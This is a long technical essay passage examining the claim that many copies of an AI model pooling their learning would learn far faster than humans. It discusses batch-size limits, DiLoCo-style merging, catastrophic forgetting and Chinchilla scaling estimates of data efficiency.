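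Hinton's evidence is that chatbots can already learn thousands of times more than any one person. Developers do train them by averaging gradients from many machines, so the method works in pretraining. But the breadth of what chatbots know doesn't show that they learn efficiently. Hinton went further in an interview with Scott Pelley, part of which appears on Digital Scholarship. He pointed out that the biggest chatbots had only about a trillion connections, against about 100 trillion in a human brain, yet knew far more. To him this suggested that they have a much better way of getting knowledge into their connections.

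That comparison leaves out how much each has read. According to Patel's figures in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, leading models train on at least 50,000 times as much text as a person takes in by adulthood. If a chatbot knows thousands of times more than a person after reading 50,000 times as much, it has learned less per word than the person has.

*인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), a March 2026 article in South Korea's OhmyNews, criticises Hinton for giving the public a misleading picture. Chatbots do nearly all their learning before release, and merging copies can create conflicts, because one copy's experience may require raising a weight that another's requires lowering.

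The criticism is right about chatbots in use, but merging doesn't have to be instant for the argument to work. A million copies that each work for a week gather about 19,000 years of experience in total, and a developer could train the next model on their records a month later. Conflicting changes aren't always harmful either. They occur in every batch of ordinary training, and a network can learn both lessons if something in the input shows which one applies. If one client wants one-page reports and another wants fifty pages, the merged model can learn both preferences as long as the input names the client. Otherwise, it may settle on a length that suits neither.

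In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) applies the argument to what models could learn on the job after release. He thinks the lack of continual learning severely limits current models, but he expects their value to jump once developers solve that problem. Copies working across the economy would learn different jobs and pool what they learned, so that one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. He thinks such a system might quickly become a superintelligence without any further improvement in its algorithms.

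Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a way this might work, which the researcher Beren Millidge suggested to him. Specialised agents would do jobs and bring what they learned back to a "hive mind" model, which would learn it through batches of further training. Patel also expects diminishing returns. The first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a great deal, the next thousand would learn less, and he doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed.

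Patel gives his most detailed picture in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. It describes a hypothetical company run by "mega-Sundar", an AI counterpart of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Mega-Sundar sends out specialised copies and reabsorbs what they learn through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct edits to the weights. Patel says he is only 25% sure that firms of AGIs will work roughly like this.

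### Bits sent and bits learned

Digital systems can exchange information far faster than people can. A model with a trillion weights, each stored as a 16-bit number, takes up 16 trillion bits. A link that carries 400 gigabits (400 billion bits) a second can send them in 40 seconds. Speech carries an estimated 39 bits a second, so dictating the same amount would take about 13,000 years.

The link is about ten billion times faster than speech, but the copies don't necessarily learn ten billion times faster. A full set of weights is the same size whether a copy has learned one fact or a whole profession. Most of the bits sent duplicate what the receiver already has, because the two copies started from the same weights. A copy also can't learn more than its experience contains. The results of 1,000 games, each a win or a loss, hold at most 1,000 bits of information, even if the change they produce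 in the weights takes 16 trillion bits to send.

People can learn a lot from the small amount of information that speech carries. At the estimated rate, 40 hours of lectures contain fewer than six million bits, which the fast link could send in about 14 microseconds. That can be enough to teach a university course without transmitting the lecturer's brain connections, because the students already know the language and much of the background and can work out a good deal themselves. Patel suggests in a footnote to his essay on firms that a narrow channel may even be useful to AI systems, since it forces the sender to compress experience into an insight.

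Weights still have one advantage over words in that the receiver does not have to study or practise. Patel illustrates this with a saxophone lesson in which each student gets only one attempt. When the student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes instructions for the next student, who reads them and tries to play. Patel says no child would learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions became, but this is roughly how users have to teach current models. Mowshowitz is less sure that it would fail, because a model can take in hundreds of thousands of words of instructions and build tools for itself, and its user can restart it from the same state as many times as necessary.

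Merging weights could therefore let copies share skills that are too hard to describe in notes. Given the 40-second figure, transmission is unlikely to be the main obstacle inside a well-equipped data centre, but only experiments can settle whether the merged weights would keep every copy's skills.

### A rough formula

The premises also leave open how much faster "far faster" is. The formula below is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data:

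learning rate relative to one human = speed-up × copies^g ÷ data disadvantage

The speed-up is how much faster than a person each copy gets through experience. The data disadvantage is how many times more experience the system needs than a person to reach the same skill. The exponent g runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the copies' learning combines. When g is 1, twice as many copies learn twice as fast. When g is 0.5, it takes four times as many copies to double the rate. When g is 0, extra copies add nothing, perhaps because they all learn the same things.

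With Hinton's figure of 10,000 and no speed-up, the results are:

| How well learning combines (g) | No data disadvantage | 2,500-fold data disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 times one human | 4 times one human |
| 0.5 | 100 times one human | 0.04 times one human |

In the worst case shown, 10,000 copies together learn at a twenty-fifth of the speed of one person. With a 2,500-fold disadvantage, they would match that person only if g were about 0.85. If g stayed at 0.5, matching one person would take 6.25 million copies. Patel puts the disadvantage of current models between thousands and millions, so 2,500 is towards the favourable end of his range.

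The argument's first premise is that the system has no data disadvantage compared with humans. If that is true, the argument holds even if the copies' learning is combined quite poorly, since learning at 100 times human speed would still be far faster than a human. But a performance-based definition of AGI doesn't guarantee the premise, so someone who calls a system AGI because of the work it can do cannot assume that copying it would produce a fast learner.

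Patel expects diminishing returns, which implies a g below 1. He suspects the gains may follow a power law in the number of copies, the form used here. If g were 0.5, going from 1,000 copies to a million would raise the learning rate about 32-fold instead of 1,000-fold. The increase would be even smaller if the copies eventually ran out of new things to see.

AlphaStar shows why g and the data disadvantage are hard to measure separately. Each agent had 16,000 matches running day and night at about 0.6 times normal speed, so each copy played roughly two to two and a half times as much in a year as a professional. If g is 1 and the data disadvantage is 350 to 500, the formula gives a learning rate about 80 to 90 times a professional's, which agrees with the comparison of 44 days and ten years. But the estimate of the data disadvantage counted the play of all the copies together, so it already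 includes anything lost in combining what they learned. Measuring that loss would require training an agent on one match at a time, and at the same speed, 1,100 years of play would take more than 1,800 years.

The formula also doesn't distinguish between learning one skill sooner and learning many skills at once. If 10,000 copies each enter a different profession that takes five years to learn, the merged system will know 10,000 professions after five years, but it won't have learned any of them in less time. Hinton's group of 10,000 people and Patel's AI that learns every job are mostly examples of learning many skills at once. AlphaStar's copies, which all practised the same game, are an example of learning one skill sooner.

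### Groups of people also learn in parallel

It may be fairer to compare 10,000 copies with an organisation of 10,000 people than with one person, because companies, armies and universities also send people out to gather different experience and bring back what they learn. If both groups have the same g, the number of members cancels out of the formula, so copying gives no advantage. The copies then learn faster only if their speed-up is larger than their data disadvantage.

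The copies could even learn more slowly than humanity as a whole. If eight billion people combine their learning with a g of 0.5, they learn about 89,000 times as fast as one person, which is nearly nine times the rate of 10,000 human-level copies that combine perfectly.

The essay on automated firms replies that people combine their learning badly because they can't copy and paste knowledge from one brain to another. A firm spends years teaching its employees what they need to know. Pichai runs Google on filtered reports and summaries, and can't absorb what hundreds of teams have found out. Mega-Sundar might learn from every customer conversation and engineering decision, and could pass what it learned on to each new copy. This would give the copies a higher g in the formula. If g were 0.7 for copies and 0.5 for people, 10,000 copies would learn about six times as fast as 10,000 people.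 If g were 0.9 for copies, they would learn about 40 times as fast.

The owners could also enlarge the group quickly by buying more computing power, while a new human worker takes about two decades to raise and educate. They could copy a team that had worked well together and give each copy a different project.

The essay supports its claim that better sharing matters by citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that societies differ in how much they innovate largely because information flows more freely in some than in others. It adds that talented people achieve more when they gather in cities and leading firms, where knowledge flows only slightly better. These examples make it plausible that merging copies would bring some benefit. But perfect sharing is very different from slightly better conversation, and the people who meet in a city bring different knowledge. Copies start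 out identical, so they are likely to overlook the same things, and each merge makes them alike again.

Human science might show how well learning combines in a very large group, but the evidence is hard to interpret. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter reports that, by his own count from four lists, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He guesses that the number of scientists rose by about as much. If so, total output hardly changed, which would put g near zero. He blames poor organisation, saying that scientists never hear about most of what others discover.

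Other commenters reply that the easy discoveries are gone. One of them worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments needed little more than a piece of graphene, a few wires and a low-temperature measurement. Later ones needed several layers in an exact arrangement, with wires in particular places and every surface perfectly clean. He also doubts what the first commenter's theory seems to imply, that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its 1700s size.

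These are informal comments, and a count of significant advances depends heavily on who made the lists. Still, which explanation is right matters for the copies. If poor communication is what holds scientists back, copies that share everything could avoid it, but if the remaining problems are simply harder, the copies would face them too.

### Whether a fast group needs a fast member

Even if the copies together learned faster than any human organisation, each copy might still learn slowly. Merging increases what a copy knows, but the copy may need as much experience as before to learn something new. If it has to negotiate with someone no other copy has met, the other 9,999 can make it better at negotiating in general, but they can't tell it what this person wants.

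Ten thousand copies that each work for a year use ten thousand years of experience in total, so pooling what they learn does not make them fast learners in Chollet's sense.

One reply is that the line between a group and its members is clear for people but not for copies. No employee has all of a company's knowledge, whereas every copy has everything the group has learned after a merge. A customer who hired one copy for a year would see a worker that kept getting better at things it had never done for that customer. For most practical purposes, that worker would be a fast learner, except when the job depended on facts that only this copy could observe.

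Broad experience may also make each copy a better learner. People who speak four languages often find a fifth easier, and pretraining on varied text gave language models their ability to learn in context. If experience of thousands of jobs had a similar effect, merging would reduce the data disadvantage as well as spread knowledge. Current models give reason for caution. They have read far more than any person, but Patel points out that they still need huge numbers of expert examples for each additional skill, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language.

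Someone could also accept that no single copy would learn quickly but deny that this matters. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject the idea of one enormous mind that improves itself until it is godlike. They expect the coming growth in machine intelligence to be plural and social if it follows the path of earlier "intelligence explosions". Human history gives this view some support. Children today probably don't learn to talk any faster than children did 10,000 years ago, but humanity as a whole now learns much faster.

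Hinton's and Patel's version of the argument would not fit a society of different AI systems very well. Copies of one model can pool what they learn by averaging their weights, but systems with different designs have no matching weights to average. They would have to share what they know by communicating, as people do. They might do this much faster than people, but each system would still have to learn from what the others sent it.

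## Experiments on pooling what many copies learn

The argument from copies depends on merging what the copies learn, which developers already know how to do. They train nearly every large model on many machines at once, each running its own copy. Researchers have measured how much time extra copies save, how rarely the copies can merge, and how much worse the merged model performs when they train separately for too long. But in almost all of these experiments every copy has the same task, and the argument is mainly about copies with different jobs.

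### Averaging gradients

The standard method, data-parallel training, is the gradient averaging that Hinton described. Each copy computes a gradient on a different part of the batch, then applies the average of all the gradients, so the copies stay identical.

Suppose four copies process 1,000 examples each, and their gradients for one weight are 0.2, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. The average is 0.15. With a step size of 0.01, every copy lowers that weight by 0.0015, including the second copy, whose examples alone would have raised it. One machine that processed all 4,000 examples would get the same result, because the average of four equal-sized groups' averages is the average of the whole. Splitting the batch therefore doesn't reduce how much is learned, but it doesn't improve data efficiency either.

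### How many copies are useful

More copies mean a larger batch, and a larger batch gives a more accurate gradient. The benefit runs out once the gradient is accurate enough, because the network still has to take one small step at a time. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described where this happens with a quantity called the gradient noise scale. In its simple form it is:

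noise scale = tr(Σ) ÷ |G|²

The numerator measures how much the gradients of single examples differ, summed over all the weights. The denominator is the squared length of the true gradient. A batch as large as the noise scale makes half as much progress per step as the true gradient would, and a batch ten times that size makes about 91% as much.

For a whole training run, McCandlish and colleagues derived a trade-off between the number of steps S and the number of examples E needed to reach a given level of skill:

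(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the smallest number of steps needed with enormous batches, and E_min is the smallest number of examples needed with tiny ones. The critical batch size is E_min divided by S_min. Training at that size takes twice the minimum number of both steps and examples.

Suppose a skill takes at least 10,000 steps and at least 10 million examples to learn, so the critical batch size is 1,000. Each copy processes ten examples per step, and a step takes one second however many copies there are.

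| Copies | Batch size | Steps | Examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,010,000 | 10.1 million | 11.7 days |
| 10 | 100 | 110,000 | 11 million | 31 hours |
| 100 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million | 5.6 hours |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million | 3.1 hours |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,100 | 1.01 billion | 2.8 hours |

Going from one copy to ten makes training about nine times faster. Going from 1,000 copies to 10,000 saves 15 minutes and uses another 900 million examples. In the rough formula for a group's learning rate, the exponent g stood for how well the copies' learning combines. Here it is about 0.96 for the first tenfold increase in copies, then 0.74, 0.26 and 0.04 for the next three. So g isn't constant, and a value measured with ten copies could be badly wrong for 10,000.

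The critical batch size varies enormously between tasks. McCandlish and colleagues found values from 20, for a small network that compresses pictures of house numbers, to more than 10 million, for the five-a-side version of the computer game Dota 2. The Dota figure is a lower bound based on the batch size OpenAI used, because a full measurement would have been too expensive. The critical batch size also tends to grow tenfold or more during training. Early on, most examples push the weights in the same direction, but later, what remains to be learned differs from one example to the next.

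This partly supports the argument from copies, since harder tasks can make use of more copies. But those tasks have a high noise scale because a single example contains little usable information, so learning them also takes a large total amount of experience.

### What newer work has changed

The critical batch size has held up better than the noise scale, the shortcut for predicting it. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size directly on two open language models with about 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They took saved versions from different points in training, trained each one for another 2 billion tokens (fragments of text) at several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably raise the loss. The critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at about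 17 million tokens. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. By starting with a small batch and doubling it twice, they trained the smaller model to a slightly better loss with 43% fewer steps.

Longer training allows larger batches, but batch size grows more slowly than the amount of data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a fitted law in which the critical batch size in tokens is 22.91 × D^0.47, where D is the number of tokens in the run. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) cites evidence that critical batch size grows mostly with the amount of data. If the law holds, a run with 100 times as much text can use batches about nine times as large but needs about eleven times as many steps. Those steps must run one after another, so a developer who wants a model to learn much more has to wait longer, however many machines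 are available.

The exact limit is uncertain. *OpenGNS* (2026) notes that researchers use "critical batch size" for different thresholds. The 2018 definition accepts a loss of half the efficiency, while a stricter one from 2024 accepts only 20% overhead. On the 2018 curve, training needs 20% more examples at a fifth of the critical batch size. Newer training methods may also move the limit. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports a 10.4-billion-token run in which the best loss changed by at most 0.004 as the batch grew from 256,000 tokens to 2 million. The fitted law would put the critical size for that run at about 1.2 million.

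Reinforcement learning is closer to learning on the job. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a language model on 4,853 mathematics problems. For each update, the model wrote eight answers to every problem in a batch, and batch sizes ranged from 64 to 4,096 problems. With batches of up to 1,024 problems, it learned about the same amount from each answer, provided the team raised the step size in proportion to the square root of the batch size. When they doubled the batch and left the step size unchanged, the model needed 67% more answers to reach the same score. At 2,048 and 4,096 problems, learning per answer no longer matched that of the smaller batches, even with the adjusted step size.

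The largest update that scaled cleanly therefore contained about 8,000 answers, so 10,000 copies contributing one attempt each would exceed it. This limit may not be general, because the largest batch covered more than four-fifths of all the problems, which left little room for variety, and Li and colleagues say their limited tuning may explain some of the failure. Copies doing thousands of different jobs might support much larger updates. *Two Clocks* (2026), another study of reinforcement learning in language models, finds critical batch sizes well below the noise scale, whereas Merrill and colleagues found them far above it. Measuring the noise is therefore not a reliable way to predict how many copies will be useful.

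### Copies that train apart

Averaging at every step requires very fast connections. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which a model with 405 billion weights needed a link of about 127 gigabits a second to spend half its time computing. When the copies merged only once every 100 steps, 2 gigabits a second was enough.

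DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) merges copies this rarely. Each copy trains alone for a set number of steps, often between 30 and 500, and then calculates how much its weights have changed. The system averages these changes and uses the average like a gradient to update a shared model. It also carries over part of the previous update, a technique called momentum. Every copy then continues from the shared model.

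In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard, Feng and colleagues reported that eight copies trained this way did as well as copies that merged at every step, with 500 times less communication. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) reproduced the result with a small model (150 million weights) and also ran training across three countries. Charles and colleagues tested models with 35 million to 10 billion weights. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, removed the need for copies to wait for each other.

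| Experiment | Copies | Reduction in communication | Result compared with merging at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douillard and colleagues | 8 | 500-fold | About equal |
| *OpenDiLoCo* | 8 | 500-fold | Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of 13.73 against 13.68 |
| Charles and colleagues, 10 billion weights | 2 | More than 100-fold | Loss 0.19% lower |
| Charles and colleagues, 10 billion weights | 4 | More than 100-fold | Loss 0.29% higher |
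| Charles and colleagues, 2.4 billion weights | 8 | Large, with a merge every 30 steps | Loss 1.1% higher |
| *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* | 8 | About 100-fold | About equal on tests of text and images, up to 9 billion weights |

These losses look tiny partly because DiLoCo's momentum improves training even without pooling. Charles and colleagues also ran DiLoCo with a single copy, which has nothing to merge, and it beat ordinary training at every model size. At 2.4 billion weights, eight copies had a 1.5% higher loss than that single copy.

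Offsetting even a small increase in loss can also require a considerably larger model and more training text. Charles and colleagues fitted a formula in which loss is proportional to N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116, where N is the number of weights and M the number of copies. It implies that going from one copy to eight raises the loss by about 2.4%, which a developer could offset with a model about 28% larger, trained on 28% more text. With 10,000 copies, the loss would be 11% higher, and the model and its training text would have to be about three times as large. But 10,000 copies is far beyond the eight used to fit the formula, which also does not account for the penalty shrinking as models grew.

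Waiting longer between merges also lowers quality. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) found that, with four copies, perplexity rose from 33.33 with a merge every 128 steps to 35.99 with one every 512. In the Google experiments, merging copies one at a time, as they finished, also lowered quality. On a mix of faster and slower chips, it reduced the average score on image tests from 37.6 to 25.7. Pausing briefly to collect results from several copies brought the score back to 37.0.

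In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) used up to 128 copies, the most in any of these experiments. They confirmed that ordinary DiLoCo gets worse as copies are added and designed a version, IsoLoCo, that loses much less. They kept the total amount of text constant, so each copy in a group of 128 read a small share of it. The comparison therefore measures the loss from dividing a fixed amount of experience. A company with copies in real jobs would hope to gain experience with each new copy, and the extra experience could easily outweigh this loss.

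### Why averaging fails when copies drift

Averaging weights can fail even when every copy has found a correct solution. Suppose a network with two weights, a and b, multiplies its input by a × b, and the task is to multiply by 1. One copy learns a = 2 and b = 0.5, while another learns a = 0.5 and b = 2, and both are correct. Averaging their weights gives a = 1.25 and b = 1.25, so the merged network multiplies by about 1.56 instead of 1.

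If the copies had stayed closer together, with weights of 1.1 and 0.91 in one and 0.91 and 1.1 in the other, the merged network would be wrong by only about 1%. DiLoCo keeps this error small by starting its copies from the same weights and merging them before they have moved far apart.

Horoi and colleagues point out that DiLoCo is a repeated form of model merging, a technique for combining models trained for different purposes. In the usual method, all the specialists start from the same general model. The developer records how training changed each specialist's weights, adds up these changes, scales the total and applies it to the general model. Among these experiments, this comes closest to merging copies with different jobs.

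Merging specialist models partly works. Horoi and colleagues report that a merged model often does better than any one specialist across all the tasks together, but worse than each specialist at that specialist's own task. The changes from each specialist's training interfere with each other, and the interference grows with the number of specialists and the length of their training. Ten thousand copies that each spend a year in a different profession would be an extreme case of both.

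Some merging methods reduce the interference by discarding small changes or changes that disagree with the majority. Iso-C, the method that worked best for Horoi and colleagues, adds up the changes, breaks the sum into independent directions, and gives every direction the same strength so that a few strong ones don't dominate. With eight copies, Iso-C did better than standard DiLoCo, even without momentum.

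A developer can also combine what the copies learned without averaging their weights. In distillation, the developer runs each specialist on a large set of inputs and trains one model to reproduce the outputs. The specialists' weights can differ by any amount, and the specialists don't even need the same design. But the new model learns only the behavior that the chosen inputs elicit, and it needs a further round of training. The developer can instead collect the records of what every copy did and train a single model on all of them, which is roughly how Patel's "hive mind" works. This replaces merging weights with ordinary training on a mixed batch, but the developer has to be able to keep the records and work out which actions were good.

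### Catastrophic forgetting

Training a network on something new can also damage skills it already has, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The gradient for a new task indicates only how to improve at that task, so training will change weights even when an older skill depends on them.

For example, suppose a model has one weight, w, and its loss is (w − 1)² on job A and (w + 1)² on job B. Training on A brings w to 1. Training on B afterwards brings w to −1, which lowers the loss on B to 0 but raises the loss on A from 0 to 4. Training on both together gives w = 0, with a loss of 1 on each. A larger network with an input that identifies the job could bring both losses to 0, but only if training on B still included some examples of A, or if something else protected the weights used for A.

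Developers commonly address this by mixing old examples into the new training, penalising changes to weights that mattered for earlier skills, or freezing the original network and training a small set of extra weights for each job. Mixing in old examples takes extra computing and requires the developer to keep them. AlphaStar used a remedy of this kind when it played training games against its own past versions. Separate weights prevent training on one job from overwriting what was learned on another, but they also prevent that learning from being shared across jobs, so they don't give every copy the experience of all the others.

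Pooling may help a model avoid forgetting. If 10,000 copies work in different jobs at the same time, each batch of their records contains many jobs, and the gradient averages over them. A single copy that learned the same jobs in sequence would lack this protection. The developer would still have to mix in older material, since the current jobs will not include everything the model learned in earlier years.

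Douillard and colleagues report that DiLoCo is robust when copies train on different kinds of data, which is encouraging, but their copies were all learning to predict text and were merged often. None of the merging experiments above tests the full process that Hinton and Patel describe, in which copies learn different jobs from their own experience, merge without losing skills, and repeat this for years.

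### How much one attempt can teach

Even perfect merging can't add information that the copies never received, and a pass or fail in reinforcement learning often carries less than its maximum of one bit. If the chance of success is p, the result carries on average

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

The expected information from an attempt that either succeeds or fails peaks at one bit, when the probability of success is 0.5. It falls to about 0.08 bits when a copy succeeds once in a hundred tries and 0.011 bits when it succeeds once in a thousand, so a copy that is still very bad at a job learns little from each attempt.

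Li and colleagues' method has the same difficulty in practice. It compares several answers to the same problem, so the model learns nothing if all of them succeed or all of them fail. With eight answers per problem and an even chance that each is right, about 99% of problems produce both right and wrong answers. When the chance is one in a hundred, fewer than 8% do. Li and colleagues filtered out problems the model always or never solved and favoured those it solved about half the time. An employer isn't free to choose jobs that a copy will fail half the time.

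Text provides far more information to learn from than pass-or-fail grades do. The 10-billion-weight model that Charles and colleagues trained in the ordinary way finished with a loss equivalent to about 3 bits per token, so a 1,000-token passage still contained around 3,000 bits that the model had not predicted. Much of that is unpredictable detail that teaches nothing useful, but an answer of the same length graded only pass or fail provides at most one bit.

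The one-bit limit applies only to the reward. A copy may also see a customer's complaint or an error message that shows exactly what went wrong. People make good use of such information, and a training method that did the same could get far more from each attempt.

### Diminishing returns from more copies

Patel's claim that each additional copy will teach the group less fits the training experiments. They suggest that returns diminish even faster than the power law he has in mind, falling almost to zero above the critical batch size. But those experiments are about averaging out noise when every copy practises the same thing. Patel's claim is also about copies running out of new things to see, which depends on how many rare situations a job contains.

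A simple model shows how much that matters. If the kth most common situation in a job occurs in proportion to 1/k², the number of different situations a group meets grows with the square root of the number of copies, which matches a g of 0.5. Going from 1,000 copies to a million then gives about 32 times as many situations. If rare situations come up more often, in proportion to 1/k^1.25, the same increase gives about 250 times as many. Returns diminish in both cases, but the millionth copy adds much more in the second.

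Data efficiency also affects the result. If a model has to see a situation 100 times before it learns how to handle it, then under the 1/k² pattern a group of copies will master only about a tenth as many situations as a group of the same size that learns from a single case. Pooling should help most with rare events, since no single worker would meet them all, but slow learners lose most of that advantage. Testing Patel's claim directly would require collecting records from copies in real jobs and training models on the experience of different numbers of copies.

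### Feedback that takes time

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that there is a different limit. He thinks AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that most work does not yet have the material to practise on. The internet holds plenty of writing about negotiation or running a company, but few records of the steps people took and what came of them. Programming is the exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. He believes the missing experience can come only from using AI in the real world, in "serial time", where one thing has to happen before the next.

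Reed also doubts that simulation could replace this experience. Whether a product is good depends on what millions of customers choose, and nobody knows their preferences until they act on them. An AI that improved itself inside a data centre might only get better at its own tests. As evidence, he notes that project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one programming benchmark. AlphaStar's dependence on recordings of human games also gives his view some support. Reed admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess.

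Reed mainly disagrees with people who expect automated AI research to produce superintelligence in isolation. In Patel's version of the argument from copies, the copies already go out to work, which is consistent with much of what Reed says about where experience comes from. The harder question for Patel's version is how much copies can shorten the time needed to gain that experience.

The wait adds up when learning a skill takes many rounds of trying something, seeing what happens and changing the approach. If it takes 20 rounds and each result takes ten minutes, as in a game of StarCraft, learning the skill takes at least a little over three hours. If each result takes a year, it takes at least 20 years. Extra copies can shorten this only by reducing the number of rounds, which they may well do, because 10,000 copies can try 10,000 approaches in the first year, while a single person has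 to choose one.

A developer can take thousands of training steps using the results of one round, so a skill that needs 10,000 steps does not need 10,000 rounds. The wait for results is most serious when today's best choice depends on the outcome of yesterday's, as when a company changes its strategy and competitors respond. It hardly matters for writing software that a computer can test in seconds.

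## Whether larger models need less data

Pooling makes learning faster but doesn't reduce the amount of experience needed, so a system would need something else to learn from little data. Greater size is one candidate, since larger models can reach the same loss from less text. The fitted formulas that developers use to plan training can be used to roughly estimate how much less.

### How large the gap is

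Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that language models receive 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as children do. He assumed that a child hears about a million words a month in a talkative home and about 100,000 in a home with little speech, which adds up to between 6 million and 60 million words by the age of five. A twenty-year-old who has also read two or three books a week for years might have taken in 400 million. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, trained on about 500 billion tokens, and DeepMind's Chinchilla, from 2022, on about a trillion. (A token is usually a little shorter than a word, which makes little difference here.) Frank estimated that models receive about 1,000 times as much language as even the keenest adult readers, or more.

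*The data black hole at the center of AI* (Patel, June 2026) gives figures for newer models. Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which adds up to about 200 million by adulthood at 16 waking hours a day. He puts the training text of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. That is 50,000 times the human total at 10 trillion tokens and 500,000 times at 100 trillion.

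Both estimates count only language. Patel guesses that everything a person sees, hears and feels before adulthood would come to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would shrink the gap to between 100-fold and 10,000-fold. He doubts this is the right correction, because people born blind or deaf miss much of this input and are just as intelligent. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading may also take in far fewer than 200 million words. This is good evidence that no single sense is essential, but it doesn't show that a person could do without all of them, since a blind child still handles objects and a deaf child still watches people.

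Frank adds that children take part in conversations that adults simplify for them, while models train on text that wasn't written for them. Researchers also disagree about how much of the gap comes from innate knowledge that people evolved.

### What the scaling law implies

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data. The best known is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

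L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on text the model has not seen, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A and B scale the loss from having too few weights and too little text, and the exponents α and β set how quickly those losses shrink as N and D grow.

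Training takes computing roughly in proportion to N × D. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore afford a larger model only by training it on less text. The best split, called compute-optimal, is the point where a slightly larger model would gain exactly as much from its size as it would lose from the missing text. In the formula, this happens when

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The part of the loss due to size is then β/α times the part due to data, so the two together equal (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.

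Now suppose the model becomes infinitely large. The part due to size disappears, and the part due to data can grow to fill the whole amount without changing the loss. If D′ is the smaller quantity of text that gives this result, then B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β, and the saving is

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

Hoffmann and colleagues reported α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which gives a saving of about 8.5. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 245 of the original training runs from a published graph and found that these constants were wrong because the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their fit has α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which lowers the saving to about 7.1.

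The same formula gives the saving for models of finite size:

| Size of the model, compared with the compute-optimal one | Saving in text, original constants | Saving in text, refitted constants | Total computing, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.1 times |
| 10 times | 3.7-fold | 3.5-fold | 2.9 times |
| 100 times | 6.0-fold | 5.3-fold | 19 times |
| 1,000 times | 7.3-fold | 6.3-fold | 160 times |
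| Infinite | 8.5-fold | 7.1-fold | Infinite |

A model ten times larger needs less than a third of the text but about three times the computing. Increasing the size beyond a hundredfold saves little more text.

Patel rounds this result to a factor of ten and uses it to argue that scaling cannot make current models as data-efficient as people. With the refitted constants, a model that now needs 100 trillion tokens would still need about 14 trillion if it were infinitely large, which is 70,000 times as many as a person encounters by adulthood. He concludes that humans are on a different scaling curve.

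Patel is answering people who explain human learning by the size of the brain. He counts 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons) in the brain and about 5 trillion weights in a leading model. If one synapse is equivalent to one weight, the brain is 20 times larger, and under the refitted law a model of that size would need about a quarter of the data. A synapse may be equivalent to more than one weight, but even a model with infinitely many weights would still need a seventh of the data.

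### How far the law can be trusted

The saving is larger for a model that was not compute-optimal. Developers often train a small model on far more text than is compute-optimal, because a small model is cheaper to run. If a model with a billion weights trained on 2 trillion tokens, most of its remaining loss comes from its small size, and by the refitted law an infinitely large model could match it with about 160 times less text. Patel's figures for leading models imply from two to a hundred or so tokens per weight, a range that includes the optimum of about 20. At 100 tokens per weight, the saving for a model with 5 trillion weights would be about 22-fold. This weakens the claim that size saves at most a factor of ten, but it closes little of a gap of 50,000-fold or more.

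A more serious difficulty is that the law comes from models with far fewer weights per token than a person has synapses per word. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with 70 million to 16 billion weights on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, whereas a person has about 500,000 synapses for every word met by adulthood. In the data that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered, the five runs closest to that ratio had more than 2.5 weights per token. The formula fitted those runs badly because their losses were unexpectedly high. The team left them out of its main fit and could not explain the high losses.

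Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found a more general problem at such extremes. The Chinchilla law adds up the effects of size and data as if they were independent, and its errors are largest where one is plentiful and the other scarce. They raised the sum of the two terms to a power k, which lets the value of extra weights depend on how much text there is:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

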